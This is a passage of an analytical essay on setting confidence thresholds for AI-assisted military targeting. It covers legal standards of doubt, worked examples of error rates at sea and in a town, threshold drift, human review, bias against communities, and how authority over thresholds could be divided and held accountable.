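Haque's minimum also has a legal version. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise it, the evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he is protected, and there must be enough reliable evidence to justify forming a belief at all. The second requirement matters for software because a classifier may give a score of 0.95 to a single blurred image, and an attacker who has no other evidence may have good reason to suspend judgment.

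A single minimum for all targets could be too strict, however. Suppose a ship's crew sees a fast object that has a 40% chance of being an incoming missile and a 60% chance of being a stray unmanned drone. Hardly anyone would want the crew to hold fire until the object was more likely than not to be a missile. The legal scholar Geoffrey Corn proposes different thresholds for different targets, borrowing from the standards that American police must meet before they search or arrest someone. He would accept "reasonable suspicion" for apparent enemy soldiers and equipment, and require "probable cause" for objects that normally have a civilian use. Civilians could be attacked only if they were more likely than not taking part in the fighting. Unconventional targets far from active fighting would require something like clear and convincing proof.

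Corn's categories would be easy to build into software as four separate thresholds. But the lowest, reasonable suspicion, is a weaker standard than "more likely than not", and it would also apply to a farmer mistaken for an enemy soldier. It is much better suited to a missile approaching a ship than to a person in a field.

The most convincing reading requires a fixed minimum of certainty before an attack on a person, and sometimes more, depending on the circumstances. Schmitt and Schauss are right that states and courts judge doubt by the circumstances, and a soldier facing an immediate attack can't gather as much evidence as an analyst with a week. But the required certainty can vary with circumstances and still never fall below a minimum. Norway's standard is the lowest that could serve as that minimum, because below it the attacker thinks the person is at least as likely to be protected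 as not.

### Turning a legal standard into a number

Two commanders may both follow an order to be "reasonably certain" while one takes it to mean 75% certain and the other 95%. If each attacks 100 people at exactly that level of certainty, the first should expect to hit 25 people who are not lawful targets, and the second 5. Neither their superiors nor an investigator could detect the difference from the order's wording. With a threshold set in software and a record of the score behind each strike, they could see the difference, and also whether someone lowered the standard halfway through a campaign.

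Sari sees no legal obstacle in principle to using a threshold in this way. A weapon that holds its fire when its confidence in a match is too low does what the doubt rule requires, because it does not treat the object as a military objective. The remaining issue is whether a reasonable commander would accept the level chosen. Sari acknowledges the contrary view of the legal scholar Damian Copeland that words such as "doubt" refer to human thinking, so a state may insist that people perform or directly control this step.

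The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey warned in 2025 that quantification can displace judgment in targeting. An officer who sees a score of 0.93 and a required score of 0.90 may conclude that the legal question is settled, although the score may measure only how much a vehicle looks like a launcher. The ICRC goes further and argues that nobody can reduce the assessment of a person's status to numerical values in a target profile. It gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he means to sell them for himself but may be a lawful target during the theft if he means to help the enemy, even though a camera would record the same actions in either case.

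Someone could still estimate that 60% of such thieves are helping the enemy. Even if accurate, the figure describes thieves in general, while the doubt rule protects this particular thief. That distinction is easy to overstate, because all evidence about one person relies on experience of similar cases. An analyst who recognises a fighter's uniform, for example, relies on the fact that most people wearing it have been fighters. The more serious problem is that a general figure leaves out whatever else the attacker knows or could find out. If a patrol has met the man and knows he is a scrap dealer, the 60% no longer applies to him.

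The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. Meeting a confidence threshold, however high, cannot show that the attacker has done so, because the threshold measures only the strength of the evidence so far. Suppose two men each have a calibrated score of 0.95. Observing the first any further would be very dangerous, but a drone already overhead could watch the second for another minute at no risk. Attacking the second man without that minute of observation would probably be unlawful, even though the probability is the same for both.

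Trumbull's article in the Lieber Institute series uses an example to show how misleading a test result can be. An imaginary weapon recognises 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but also mistakes one in ten school buses for an armoured vehicle. If an area contains ten armoured vehicles and one bus, about 99% of the weapon's identifications will be correct. If it contains ten armoured vehicles and 100 buses, the weapon will identify about ten of each as targets, and just under half of its identifications will be correct. With its threshold unchanged, the weapon would then narrowly fail to meet even Norway's standard.

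Trumbull suggests launching the weapon at night and programming it to stay at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are usually parked. Staying away from schools means the weapon encounters fewer buses, so each identification is more likely to be correct. Launching at night doesn't make the identification more certain. It makes it less likely that children are on a bus the weapon hits, but a parked school bus is still a civilian object.

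A numerical threshold therefore works better as a minimum requirement than as permission to attack. A force could forbid any attack below a score of 0.95 and still require an officer to consider what the score leaves out. This would keep most of the benefit of a written standard that investigators can check. The rule would fail if officers came to treat every score above 0.95 as approval. Given Dorsey's warning, commanders should expect this unless they guard against it.

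### Whether verification ends at launch

With many autonomous weapons, nobody knows at launch which object the weapon will strike. The ICRC concludes that people must make the legal assessments before activation, because the weapon will then act without them. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation. The commander must make sure that every possible strike will be lawful, throughout the area where the weapon operates and for as long as it is active, and must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes.

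Sari replies that a commander can decide before launch that launchers are lawful targets and how good a match must be, but nobody can confirm that a particular vehicle is a launcher until the weapon finds it. Part of the duty to verify targets therefore continues after activation. According to Sari, anyone who insists that only people may make legal assessments must either conclude that no weapon that selects its own targets can ever be lawful, which the ICRC doesn't claim, or accept that machines may carry out some of the verification.

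The ICRC's position is less rigid than this suggests. It also says that instructions given in advance are not enough, and that commanders must keep collecting information during an attack where feasible and cancel it if the target turns out not to be military. The ICRC could also answer that a commander judges before launch that anything in the area that matches the profile will be a lawful target. That judgment is plausible for a submarine with a distinctive sonar signature, but much less plausible for the ICRC's own example of utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, since fleeing civilians may be driving similar ones.

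Even for the submarine, the weapon has to determine after launch whether the object matches the profile. Sari is right that this is part of verification. But showing that a machine may lawfully perform a task doesn't show that it can perform it well, and Sari accepts that how well it performs depends on the technology and the circumstances.

The two views place different demands on a threshold. Suppose a weapon will search an area for six hours, and the commander expects one lorry for every launcher. The commander chooses a cut-off at which a raw score is nine times as common among launchers as among lorries, so a vehicle at the cut-off has a 90% chance of being a launcher. Two hours into the search, a column of refugees arrives, raising the ratio to 20 lorries for every launcher. A vehicle at the same cut-off now has a 9/29, or about 31%, chance of being a launcher.

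In the ICRC's view, the commander should have considered before launch whether refugees might come. If that was foreseeable, the commander should have chosen a stricter threshold, a shorter search or a different weapon. The threshold has to work in the worst conditions the commander could reasonably expect, not only in average ones. This is why the ICRC wants limits on the area and duration of such attacks. In its August working paper, the ICRC again called for banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and for limiting the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

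In Sari's view, verification was not complete at launch, so the weapon must still be able to verify its target after the refugees arrive. If a fixed threshold no longer gives enough certainty, the weapon must be able to detect the change and then adjust the threshold, break off the attack or return the decision to a person. If the weapon adjusted its own threshold, Sari's doubt about whose legal judgment it was applying would arise again. Breaking off is safer, but a weapon that did so at every sign of civilians would be of little use near a town.

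On Sari's view, the duty to do everything feasible requires people to help check a target if they can feasibly do so more reliably than the weapon, other things being equal. A threshold of 0.95 may therefore be lawful for a weapon that has lost contact with its operator over open country, but unlawful for the same weapon if an analyst with a working video link could have looked at the vehicle before the strike.

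## How far thresholds should vary with circumstances

A commander who changes a threshold may be correcting for new facts or changing how much a civilian's life counts, and the new number alone isn't enough to tell which. One test is to hold the weight given to each life fixed and ask whether the threshold would still have to change.

### Four reasons to change a threshold

Where the base rate of targets is lower, the cut-off on the system's raw score has to rise, as explained earlier, but the threshold on a true probability stays the same. The adjustment is purely factual and doesn't change the value judgment behind the threshold.

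When fog or distance makes a sensor less reliable, the threshold should also change for factual reasons. Weaker evidence moves the best policy closer to what someone would do with no evidence at all, which can mean flagging more people or fewer. Kaivanto and Steel discuss a test for lead poisoning, which affected about 12% of the population. A 1991 study implied that missing a case was about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. If the test were almost useless, the best policy would be to flag nearly everyone. As the test improves, the best share of healthy people to flag falls, but it approaches 5% only when the test is almost perfect. In targeting, a bad sensor can have the opposite effect, as in the earlier example of a weak classifier that should flag almost nobody because threats are rare.

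If a missed launcher would kill ten people instead of one, lowering the cost ratio reflects a change in the expected consequences. If a government decides that its own soldiers' lives count double, the new threshold reflects a change in values, even though nothing on the battlefield has changed. An officer who says only that "the stakes are higher" could mean either kind of change.

An attacker who can look again needs to be more certain before striking at once, as in the earlier case of the man who can be found again. How much more certain depends mainly on facts, such as the chance of losing sight of the target. Devitt and colleagues observe that as surveillance has improved, people increasingly expect militaries to hold fire when uncertain.

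HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB give a hypothetical example of what waiting can reveal. An enemy armoured vehicle stops beside a school. The software can't make out the movement around the vehicle and recommends sending a drone, which finds wounded soldiers, whom nobody may attack. A higher confidence score for "armoured vehicle" would not have revealed them.

### A ship at sea and a town

The Phalanx is an automatic gun that the US Navy brought into service in 1980 and more than twenty other states have since adopted. According to Sari, it searches for incoming threats, evaluates them and fires without input from an operator. Suppose that one classifier controls a gun like this on a ship and also searches a town for armed vehicles. As in the earlier worked example, its raw scores average 0 for non-targets and 3 for targets. Real systems for these two jobs would use different sensors, but using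 the same scores for both shows how much the circumstances matter.

The commander's values are also the same in both places: causing a death is three times as bad as failing to prevent one.

- **At sea**, half of the fast objects approaching the ship are missiles. Most of the others are drones and decoys, but one in thirty is an aircraft with ten people aboard. A mistaken engagement therefore kills a third of a person on average, which counts triple, as 1 unit of harm. A missile that gets through kills ten sailors, or 10 units. The cost ratio is 1/10, or 0.1.
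- **In the town**, 100 of 10,000 vehicles are armed. A mistaken strike kills three civilians, which counts as 9 units, and a missed armed vehicle kills one person, or 1 unit. The cost ratio is 9.

The formulas given earlier turn these assumptions into thresholds.

| | Ship | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Odds against a target | 1 | 99 |
| Cost ratio k | 0.1 | 9 |
| Probability threshold, k / (k + 1) | 0.09 | 0.90 |
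| Raw cut-off, 1.5 + (ln k + ln odds against) / 3 | 0.73 | 3.76 |

Under the same values, the ship should fire at an object that is ten times as likely to be harmless as to be a missile, but firing in the town requires near certainty. The next table shows the results of using each raw cut-off in both places.

| Cut-off | Missiles missed, of 100 | Harmless objects engaged, of 100 | Armed vehicles found, of 100 | Civilian vehicles flagged, of 9,900 |
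|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's, 0.73 | 1 | 23 | 99 | 2,296 |
| Town's, 3.76 | 78 | 0 | 22 | 1 |

The system would flag almost a quarter of the civilian vehicles in the town if it used the ship's cut-off. Using that cut-off there implies that missing one armed vehicle is as bad as striking 990 civilian ones.

Part of the error comes from the base rate and part from the stakes. If an engineer recalibrates the scores for the town's base rate but keeps the ship's probability threshold of 0.09, the raw cut-off rises to 2.26 and the number of civilian vehicles flagged falls from 2,296 to 117. Correcting the cost ratio as well reduces the number to 1.

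At sea, the town's cut-off would let 78 of 100 missiles through, killing about 780 people. Even with the base rate corrected, a probability threshold of 0.90 would miss 22 missiles.

The low threshold at sea is right only if the sea is almost empty. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. If one harmless object in thirty were an airliner carrying that many people, the cost ratio would rise from 0.1 to 2.9 and the probability threshold from 0.09 to 0.74.

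### Fixed, preset and self-adjusting thresholds

A single fixed threshold is easy to test, and nobody can lower it to get quick results. But the two missions show how badly it can fail, and Sari thinks that looking for one fixed level of certainty is also misguided as a matter of law.

Thresholds can vary with circumstances without every strike needing its own. Kaivanto and Steel make a similar point about science. They think it would be unreasonable to work out a separate threshold for every experiment, because the consequences of errors and the base rates are so hard to estimate. Scientific fields set their own conventions instead. Many use a significance level of 5%, while particle physics uses about one in three million. The military equivalent would be a preset threshold for each kind of mission, such as missile defence at sea or a search of a town.

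A preset can be unsuitable because someone selected the wrong one, or because the mission changed after it started, as when a ship enters a busy strait. People under pressure for results can also change presets gradually. Suppose officers in the town lower the cut-off by 0.25 each week while the mix of vehicles stays the same.

| Weeks of lowering | Cut-off | Armed vehicles found, of 100 | Civilian vehicles flagged, of 9,900 | Implied cost ratio |
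|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 22 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 3.51 | 30 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 3.26 | 40 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.01 | 49 | 13 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2.76 | 59 | 28 | 0.45 |

Each week the officers can report finding more armed vehicles. After four weeks they are acting as if a missed vehicle were more than twice as bad as a mistaken strike, though nobody has argued for that. The benefits are also easier to see than the harm, because a force counts the armed vehicles it destroys but may never learn that another vehicle it struck was civilian.

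A shortage of targets is a reason to raise the raw cut-off, though it reportedly led Lavender's users to lower their threshold. If the force has destroyed half of the armed vehicles, those that remain are rarer, so the cut-off that matches a cost ratio of 9 rises from 3.76 to 4.00. An army can reduce drift in its thresholds by recording a reason for each change and refusing to accept "too few targets" as one.

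A threshold that the system adjusts itself could respond to changes during a mission, such as the arrival of refugees. The system would have to estimate the new base rate, and the obvious way is to count the vehicles with target-like scores. But that count also rises when more civilian vehicles resemble targets, so the system can lower its cut-off just when it is making more mistakes. Suppose that on market day, 300 of the town's civilian vehicles are farm lorries with the same scores as armed vehicles. The system counts 400 target-like vehicles instead of 100, estimates the base rate at 4%, and lowers its cut-off from 3.76 to 3.29. It then flags 116 of the lorries, whereas the old cut-off would have flagged 67, which was already far too many.

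Learning from users can cause similar problems. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2025 report *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* notes that a system with feedback loops may adopt the preferences of individual users. If hurried officers approve nearly every flag and the system counts each approval as a correct identification, it may lower its threshold further.

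Sari's worry that a self-adjusting weapon may remake the human's decision applies to some adjustments more than others. If a commander sets a cost ratio of 9 and the system only updates its estimate of the base rate, it applies the commander's decision to new facts, much as a gunner corrects for wind. If the system learns the ratio from officers' approvals, it replaces the commander's decision. But the market-day example shows that a system can do great harm even without changing the ratio.

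A partial solution is to let the system become stricter automatically but require a person to approve any loosening. That works in the town, where the main danger is misidentification. At sea, a system that became stricter by mistake could let missiles through, so it should probably keep its preset there unless a person changes it. Presets are the best starting point for both missions because a force can test them in advance and notice when someone changes them.

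### Referring a case to a person

Instead of choosing between "target" and "not a target", a system can abstain and refer the case to a person. The earlier example of a second look at doubtful vehicles is an instance of Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who developed it for machines that read printed characters. Let a missed threat cost 1, a misidentified civilian k, and a referral r, which covers the delay and the reviewer's time. If the reviewer always finds the right answer, the system should

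- flag the object if its probability of being a target is at least 1 − r/k,
- dismiss it if the probability is at most r,
- refer it if the probability is in between.

This range exists only if r is less than k / (k + 1), the threshold the system would use without referrals. In the town, a referral can be worthwhile if it does less than 90% of the harm of missing a vehicle. At sea, the limit is 9% of the harm of missing a missile. A missile 10 kilometres away and travelling at 300 metres a second will hit the ship in about 33 seconds, so pausing to ask an officer could easily do more harm than that.

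HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB describe a referral of this kind in their imagined case of the fishing boat with a harpoon. A submarine's software gives the boat a score of 28% for "training ship", which counts as civilian, and 20% for "patrol boat", which is military. Because the scores are so close, it warns the officer and displays the possible consequences of each mistake. In another scenario, software guarding a camp detects a group of people but can't determine whether they are playing, running or digging. The officer points a camera at them and sees children playing. Both scenarios are a manufacturer's illustrations of a concept, not test results, and in both the software detects its own uncertainty. This kind of referral would miss an error made with high confidence, such as a classifier giving an unfamiliar combine harvester a score of 0.95 for "launcher".

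Researchers call this approach selective prediction. They judge it by how the system's error rate on the cases it answers falls as it declines to answer more cases. A system can look excellent on this measure by referring all the difficult cases to people, so a buyer also needs to know how many cases it refers.

With conformal prediction, the system lists every category it can't rule out for a new vehicle, and refers the case if the list includes both "launcher" and "lorry". The developer sets aside labelled examples and uses them to choose the score below which the system rules a category out. This gives a statistical guarantee that the list will include the true category in, say, at least 95% of cases, provided the new vehicles resemble the examples.

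A system can meet a 95% guarantee without finding any launchers. If 99% of vehicles are lorries, one that always answers "lorry" is right 99% of the time. A developer can avoid this by requiring 95% for each category separately. But among 10,000 vehicles, up to 5% of the 9,900 lorries, or 495, could still be labelled only as "launcher", along with at most 100 real launchers. A commander might take "95% guaranteed" to mean that 95% of the flags were correct, when in this case the figure would be about 17% at most.

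Human review also changes the best threshold for the machine. Suppose people review every flag, catching a share c of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejecting a share w of the right ones. A wrong flag now does harm only if the reviewer misses it, and a right flag helps only if the reviewer approves it. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, the machine should use a cost ratio of

k × (1 − c) / (1 − w).

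The table applies this to the town, where k is 9.

| Reviewer | Wrong flags caught | Right flags rejected | Ratio for the machine | Best probability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 9 | 0.90 |
| Rejects half of all flags at random | 50% | 50% | 9 | 0.90 |
| Catches half of the errors | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.83 |
| Catches most of the errors | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.50 |

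Human review therefore justifies a lower threshold only if the reviewer can tell wrong flags from right ones. With the best reviewer in the table, the machine can use a raw cut-off of 3.03. It flags 49 armed vehicles and 12 civilian ones, and the reviewer approves 44 of the armed vehicles and about 1 of the civilian ones. Without review, the strict cut-off would find only 22 armed vehicles for a similar number of mistakes. But if the force lowers the cut-off to 3.03 and the reviewer approves everything, it hits 12 civilian vehicles. The total harm is then about 160 units, compared with 100 if the force had switched the system off and missed every armed vehicle.

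It is therefore essential to know how many errors reviewers catch, but there is little evidence about this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, describes automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, as insufficiently tested for military decision support. It also points out that AI errors now tend to be plausible rather than obvious, which makes them harder to catch. A reviewer who looks at the same blurred image as the classifier may make the same mistake. A force could measure its reviewers' performance by mixing cases with known answers into their work, but the test would have to match the speed and workload of real operations.

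### One threshold, unequal errors

Even within one town, a single threshold can put some civilians at much greater risk than others. Suppose that half of 10,000 civilians belong to a community whose ordinary habits resemble those of fighters, so that their scores average 1 instead of 0. With the threshold of 3.76, the system would flag, on average, about 14 of the 5,000 people in that community and fewer than 1 of the 5,000 others. Members of the community would be 34 times as likely to be flagged.

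*Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives examples of how this might happen. A developer may treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers often use them. Groups of men with rifles may be hunting or celebrating. SIPRI adds that software may classify a disabled person's shouting or failure to respond as hostile, and that a weapon trained to recognise surrender only by two raised arms may miss other gestures.

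Bias can also cause an attacker to miss civilians when checking whether anyone is near a target. A detector trained on few images of wheelchair users may not find them, and one that relies on phone activity may overlook people without phones. The problem can grow during a war even if the software stays the same. SIPRI reports that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% in conflict. If a detector missed 30% of people with disabilities and 5% of everyone else, that increase alone would raise the share of civilians it missed from 9% to 12.5%.

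Giving each group its own cut-off can make false positive rates equal but detection rates unequal. In the example, the community whose civilians score higher would need a cut-off of 4.76. If its fighters score the same as other fighters, the system would find only 4% of them, compared with 22% of the others. An enemy who noticed this would have a reason to recruit from that community or imitate its habits, which would put its civilians in more danger.

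Different base rates cause a conflict even when the classifier recognises targets equally well in both places. The false positive rate follows from three other numbers:

false positive rate = true positive rate × odds of a target × (1 − precision) / precision.

Suppose a system finds 80% of the targets in two districts of 10,000 people, and 80% of its flags are correct in both.

| | Targets | Found | Civilians flagged | False positive rate |
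|---|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 100 | 80 | 20 of 9,900 | 0.2% |
| District B | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 of 8,000 | 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both districts, but a civilian in B is about 25 times as likely to be misidentified. Lowering B's false positive rate to 0.2% would mean finding fewer targets there, requiring more reliable flags, or both. As long as the base rates differ and the system makes some mistakes, it can't equalise flag reliability, the share of targets found and the false positive rate all at once.

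Whether to equalise precision or the risk to civilians is a moral question. An officer may say that the force demands equally strong evidence against everyone it attacks, and equal precision comes closest to that. A civilian in B can reply that she faces 25 times the risk only because more fighters live nearby, which she did nothing to cause. Her complaint has merit, but lowering the cut-off in A would equalise the risk only by endangering more people there. It is better to reduce the errors in B with better data or closer review, and to publish both measures so that nobody can claim equal precision means equal risk.

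The law of armed conflict forbids "adverse distinction", meaning discrimination on grounds such as race, sex or religion. According to SIPRI, the ban clearly protects people in a party's power, such as prisoners of war, but states have not agreed whether it applies to targeting. If it does, cut-offs that differ by ethnic group would need a strong justification. A uniform cut-off might need one too, because the ban also covers identical treatment that affects groups unequally, such as serving all prisoners the same meal regardless of religious dietary rules.

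SIPRI based its findings on existing literature, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. These findings are good evidence of how bias could cause harm, but they include no measured error rates for any military system. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests language models for regional differences. It puts them in charge of simulated military decisions, counts how often each model chooses a purely civilian target, and compares the results across regional conflicts. A similar test for a targeting classifier would report its false positive rate separately for each community it might encounter.

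That would require labelled data about those communities, and collecting it may mean more surveillance of the civilians the data is supposed to protect. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted preferred to avoid the problem by keeping AI-enabled autonomous weapons out of populated areas, where conditions change too much for any dataset to represent them well.

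## Who should have authority over the threshold

An engineer may know that lowering a threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 will add about 390 false positives, but not that refugees are using the road. The commander who knows about the refugees may never have seen the error counts. A minister may know neither, but has the authority to send soldiers into danger. Whoever sets a threshold needs four things that people seldom combine:

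- knowledge of the error curve, meaning how many mistakes of each kind the system makes at each setting, and in what conditions someone measured them
- knowledge of the situation, such as how rare targets are, what a missed one would do and whether there is time to look again
- legitimate authority to expose people to the risk
- answerability afterwards to an investigator, a court or an electorate

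Legitimate authority is the hardest kind to establish. Soldiers serve under a chain of command that leads to their own government, but the civilians whom a system might misidentify usually live in another country and have not authorised anyone to set the threshold. The law of armed conflict is the closest they have to a say, so anyone's claim to set the threshold depends partly on being bound by that law.

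### The candidates

Engineers know the error curve best, because they run the tests. They also work far from the pressure that reportedly led Lavender's users to lower their threshold, so a threshold engineers set in peacetime would probably stay in place during heavy fighting. But they know little about the mission, and the law places few duties on them. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) describes a gap between technical expertise, which is mostly in industry, and legal obligations, which fall mostly on states. Companies are not parties to the Geneva Conventions. British law makes it a crime for anyone to help commit the gravest violations, but those crimes concern the use of a system rather than its design.

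In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI models to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of them. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then took unprecedented coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The dispute wasn't about a threshold, but a supplier that locked a minimum score into its software would raise a similar question about how much authority suppliers should have. An elected government can fairly object if a company decides how much danger soldiers must accept. But a company that has never tested its classifier below 0.80 can fairly refuse to vouch for it there, because that is a judgment about evidence, which engineers are qualified to make.

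Commanders know the situation and already have a legal duty to verify targets. Sari and Evans argue that people who hand a task to a machine keep their duties under the law. They discuss a fictional case from a British defence laboratory in which a commander orders an urgent strike on the advice of software with flawed data about civilian movements, causing excessive deaths. The laboratory asks whether the commander or the developers are responsible. Sari and Evans reply that the commander almost certainly broke the law by relying on the advice without good reason to trust it. If commanders must answer for a strike, they should have some control over the threshold behind it. Giving them control has drawbacks, though, because they also want the mission to succeed and many will not know what a lower threshold would do.

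Operators in the field often have the latest information, and may notice children climbing into a lorry that the software flagged a minute earlier. But an operator may be in danger and have only seconds to decide. Some operators may also be more cautious than others, so civilians in the same street would get unequal protection if operators set the threshold. It makes sense to let operators hold fire on anything the system flags, but not to let them lower the threshold. Soldiers defending themselves would still act on what they can see. The power to hold fire also protects few people if operators have no time to use it. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

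Military lawyers can tell a commander that a threshold is too low to be lawful, but the law doesn't specify a number. Sari and Evans note that there is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. These thresholds imply that a mistaken strike is about 2.6, 4.3 or 49 times as bad as missing a valid target, and legal training doesn't show which ratio is right.

Lawyers may also have little time. In a memo signed in September 2026, Hegseth asked for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Delay can kill soldiers who are waiting for protection from drones, but a lawyer with 10 days will have to accept whatever error rates the developer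 supplies.

Political leaders have the strongest claim to legitimacy, at least towards their own soldiers and citizens. Horvitz and colleagues, whose recommendations formed part of a US national security commission's final report in 2021, argue that democratic values and the rule of law should govern the trade-offs encoded in a system. Political leaders also decide how much to spend on testing and reviewers. But they are far from the battlefield, and foreign civilians don't vote in their elections. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, found that a clear majority of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. The survey concerned deliberate bombing in an imagined war, so it does not measure how people weigh misidentified civilians against missed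 threats. But it suggests that public approval alone would give foreign civilians little protection.

### Dividing the decision

None of these people has everything the job needs, so the obvious solution is to divide it. Political leaders, advised by lawyers, would set a minimum threshold. Commanders would choose a threshold at or above that minimum for each mission. Engineers would supply measured error rates, convert the commander's choice into a setting, and make sure the setting doesn't change unnoticed.

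Suppose a ministry forbids attacks on any vehicle in a populated area unless it is at least 80% likely to be a lawful target. In the earlier example of a town with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are armed and all of those are lawful targets, that corresponds to a raw cut-off of 3.49. The commander thinks a mistaken strike is nine times as bad as a missed vehicle, so he or she chooses 90%. The engineers convert this to a cut-off of 3.76 and report how many errors of each kind to expect.

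The ministry has to state its minimum confidence threshold as a probability, because the raw score that corresponds to a given probability differs from place to place. It also needs a separate, much lower minimum for a ship under missile attack.

A software update could break this arrangement even if nobody changes the threshold. Suppose a new version adds 0.5 to every raw score. The cut-off is still 3.76, but it now admits vehicles that would have scored 3.26 before. The chance that a vehicle at the cut-off is armed drops from 90% to about 66%, which is below the ministry's floor. The expected number of civilian vehicles flagged rises from about 1 to about 5. To prevent this, engineers would have to repeat the tests after every update and withhold the new version until they had recalculated the cut-off.

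New Pentagon rules on software development cover part of this problem. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and developers who use AI must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. A rule for thresholds would also have to cover changes that people write themselves and settings that a unit alters without changing code.

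Somebody also has to estimate the base rate, and none of the three parties is an obvious choice. If the town has 20 armed vehicles instead of the assumed 100, a vehicle at the cut-off of 3.76 has a 64% chance of being armed, even though the commander asked for 90% and the engineers correctly converted that into a cut-off. Engineers don't know the town, and commanders who need targets have an incentive to believe that targets are common. Intelligence staff who aren't under pressure to supply targets are probably best placed to make the estimate, but they should have to give a range and say when it expires.

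### The casualty cut-off value

The US military has already used a number set by policy and applied by commanders, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. It was the number of expected civilian deaths at which a strike needed approval from a higher authority. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that, during the invasion of Iraq, commanders had needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all were approved.

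The value could vary with the target. +972 Magazine quotes General Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, as saying that it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden but was typically zero for a low-level commander. The magazine's sources said that the Israeli army allowed officers to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant that Lavender marked. A written number makes such differences visible and lets a government tighten its policy by changing a single figure.

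The main criticism is that the number replaced judgment. Marc Garlasco, formerly the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in 2007 that up to 29 expected deaths in a strike on Saddam Hussein was "not a problem", while 30 meant asking Rumsfeld or the president. The legal test is whether the expected deaths are excessive compared with the military advantage of that particular strike. A strike expected to kill 25 people could fail that test by a wide margin even if it needs nobody else's approval. The cutoff also gives a planner whose estimate is 31 an incentive to find a reason to lower it to 29.

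Commanders may have proposed only the strongest cases to Rumsfeld, so his approval of more than 50 strikes doesn't prove that his review was a formality. But a check that never refuses a request gives outsiders little evidence that it works. A ministry that lets commanders request exceptions to a threshold should therefore at least record how many requests it refuses.

The casualty cut-off value cannot replace a confidence threshold, because it limits only expected bystander deaths, which planners estimate assuming they have identified the target correctly. If they mistake a school for a barracks, their estimate won't include the children inside. If a force killed 100 targeted people who were each 90% likely to be fighters, about 10 of them would not be fighters, even if every strike met a cut-off value of zero.

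The cut-off value determined who had to approve a strike, while the floor would forbid some strikes altogether. A force could combine the two, for example by letting a commander choose any threshold above 90% alone, requiring a superior's written approval for one between 80% and 90%, and forbidding anything lower.

### Where the division could fail

Few commanders have studied error curves, and one who picks 90% because it sounds high isn't exercising much judgment. But they don't need to understand the mathematics. An engineer could show the commander of the town that a cut-off of 3.76 finds 22 armed vehicles and flags 1 civilian one, while 3.01 finds 49 and flags 13. Most officers could form a view about that choice. Sari and Evans add that commanders needn't test systems themselves and may rely on other people's expertise where appropriate. It is still difficult to convey how unreliable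 the counts are. If the engineers tested the software in dry weather and it is now snowing, they should say so next to the numbers, and sometimes they should refuse to give any numbers.

A more serious objection is that people who can change the threshold will be tempted to lower it. A floor limits how far they can go, and a record of each change makes gradual lowering easier to see. But people who want more targets can often get them without changing the threshold. If the staff in the town estimate that there are 400 armed vehicles instead of 100, the engineers will lower the raw cut-off to match. The screen still shows a threshold of 90%, but a vehicle at the cut-off now has only a 69% chance of being armed. Widening the definition of a target, as Lavender's users reportedly did, would have a similar effect. An inspector who checks only the threshold would miss both changes. To find them,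 someone outside the unit needs to take a random sample of flagged cases, including those nobody attacked, and establish what each one really was.

Removing the setting would not solve this, because people under pressure could still change the estimate or the definition. But a fixed setting may be better for units whose work nobody can inspect.

Shared authority may also leave nobody responsible. After a mistaken strike, the minister can say that the floor was lawful, the commander that the threshold was well above it, and the engineer that the error rates were correct on the test range. The best solution is to decide in advance who must explain each kind of failure.

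| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The floor was too low | Ministers and the lawyers who advised them |
| The threshold did not suit the mission | The commander |
| The error rates were wrong, or an update changed the scores unnoticed | The engineers, and the officials who accepted the system |
| The estimate of how common targets were had no good basis | The intelligence staff |
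| An operator ignored clear signs of a mistake | The operator |
| Everybody did their job, and a foreseen error occurred | The government that accepted the error rate |

Several rows may apply to one strike, but none removes the commander's legal duty. The engineers' mistake does not excuse a commander who had reason to doubt their figures. Investigators may be too quick to stop at the commander because the law makes that case easiest to bring. A record of the floor, the threshold, the software version and the base-rate estimate behind each strike would let them investigate beyond the commander.

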